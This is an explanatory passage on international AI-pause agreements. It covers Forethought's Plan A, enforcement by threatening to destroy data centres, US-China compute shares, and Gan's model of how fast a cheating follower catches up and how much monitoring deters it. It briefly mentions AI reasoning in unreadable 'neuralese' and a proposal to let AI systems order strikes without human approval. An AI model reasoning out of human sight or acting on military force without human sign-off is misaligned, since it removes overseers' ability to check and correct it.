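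Forethought doubts that two countries could enforce an AI agreement by threatening to destroy both sides' data centres after a violation. Inspectors might take days to notice a breach, by which time the violator could have copied its model weights and methods to another site. The other government would then have to choose between destroying both countries' data centres and keeping its own to compete in the race. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because each side refrains from attacking, this arrangement works only if each side would attack after a violation. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and many robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests giving reliable AI systems the authority to strike without human approval, which might prevent hesitation but would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

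Even a successful strike would destroy only hardware, so a violator with a small hidden stock of chips could go on using the formerly banned techniques.

### The effect on the balance between the United States and China

Publication would also let China catch up with American methods, and Plan A's construction programme would let it catch up in chips. In the figures Forethought cites, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040, their shares are 35% and 20%.

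If American methods begin six months ahead, h = 1.7 at the historical rate, and the United States starts with 10 times China's compute and about 17 times its effective compute. By 2040, with the same public methods on both sides, the ratio of effective compute is only 1.75. If the two governments destroyed the new data centres and went back to their original chips, the ratio would rise to 10, but the United States would have permanently lost the factor of 1.7 from better methods.

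On these assumptions, the growth in China's stock of chips matters much more than the spread of methods while the deal lasts, but the effect of publishing methods is more permanent. A large discovery could make that effect bigger than a six-month lead suggests. Forethought expects China to have caught up in chip technology as well.

Forethought thinks Chinese dominance could end in a single worldwide dictatorship, but it judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by much more than it would increase the chance of this outcome. Plan A deliberately spreads AI power across several countries, so the dispute is partly about whether a large American lead protects other countries or threatens them.

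### Slowing chips instead of methods

Forethought would start with the compute-limited approach to avoid building up a huge stock of chips, and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If governments later found that they could monitor and destroy data centres quickly enough, they could switch to adding compute. Starting with Plan A would make the opposite switch much harder, because companies and governments would have to give up data centres and factories they had already paid for.

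A larger model can gain ability while still reasoning in readable words, whereas new methods might rely on neuralese, which people can't read. Better methods also leak to covert projects. To limit what these projects gain, Forethought suggests strengthening security, favoring methods that help only in very large runs, and designing software around chips that covert projects don't have.

Stronger security could enlarge the algorithmic overhang unless inspectors had their own access. Large-scale methods and specialised software avoid this problem because a verifier can know about a method that a covert project lacks the chips to use.

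The AI Futures Project replies that spreading methods while holding compute down would make hidden chips more important. One of its members, discussing a more extreme plan to dismantle the chip industry, said a secret project with 100,000 chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give a real one in a world that had stopped making chips. Another participant answered that intelligence agencies would probably find such a project and that its chips would soon wear out. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer. It leans towards starting with methods because it thinks that choice is easier to reverse, but this advantage shrinks if the methods leak or governments publish them.

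### Gan's model of a follower

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a leading country has to respond if a follower secretly breaks a pause. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability changes according to

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

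F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a basic speed a and increases with the follower's research capacity, which grows at rate γ. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents the help that more capable AI gives to researchers. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap between them each month.

At the start, the follower gains about 0.0062 a month from diffusion and 0.0014 from its own research, so diffusion supplies 81% of its progress. When the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes. A follower that was six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up. In a simpler version where its own research runs at constant speed, the catch-up time is

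T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × G / a)

where G is the initial gap. The logarithm appears because each month's diffusion is a share of whatever gap remains.

Most of the numbers describe an assumed scenario, including the 12 months:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's initial lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Catch-up time when the pause begins | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
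| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Growth of research capacity | Doubles every 12 months | Calculated from assumed inputs |
| Diffusion rate, δ | 10.6% of the gap a month | Fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
| National payoffs and monitoring cost | Arbitrary units | Chosen for illustration |

### The shrinking response window

During the pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries keep acquiring chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and takes less time to catch up. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time available to discover and answer the cheating. It equals the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. In the main example, that delay is zero.

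| Month of the pause when cheating begins | Follower's catch-up time | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

The last column comes from a game with assumed payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both cooperate and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2, or 1.0 if the other country discovers the cheating in time and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

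If discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, a window of w months requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring at level m costs each country 27m, and that neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This limits m to about 0.056, so the window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which neither country would pay for enough monitoring.

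The date when cooperation ends is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the monitoring cost moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents cooperation from starting. A two-month delay in responding moves it to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation in Gan's example lasts until month 25.5. Plan A's final pause would last five years, so it would need considerably better conditions than those in the main example.

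The game also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, but in Gan's own simulation, a follower that did so would still lose the race to build the most advanced AI after the leader resumed work. The deadline therefore matters only if the follower could do something important with a temporary lead. Even with enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on average, a government that cheated would still have a 68% chance of escaping timely discovery.

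### Faster diffusion and warning time

Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Publication would instead raise the rate. Doubling it in Gan's equation, with the other inputs unchanged, shortens the initial catch-up time to about nine months. The catch-up time would then fall below 6.9 months around month 11 of the pause, instead of month 18.9.

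This result holds only if publication leaves the speed of the follower's own research unchanged. Gan also compares followers that start at the same speed but get different shares of their progress from diffusion. A follower that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch up, while one that gets 41% needs only 7.6 months, because its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. If publication led a rival to copy more and do less research of its own, some of the lost warning time would be restored.

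Publication before the pause could also let the rival catch up. When Gan assumes the two countries have equal compute and capability, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to win decisively. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation cannot begin at the assumed monitoring cost.

However, public records could make monitoring cheaper. If diffusion is twice as fast but monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible past month 30 under the same equations. Publication may not halve the cost, though, because public logs would do little to help inspectors find undeclared chips.
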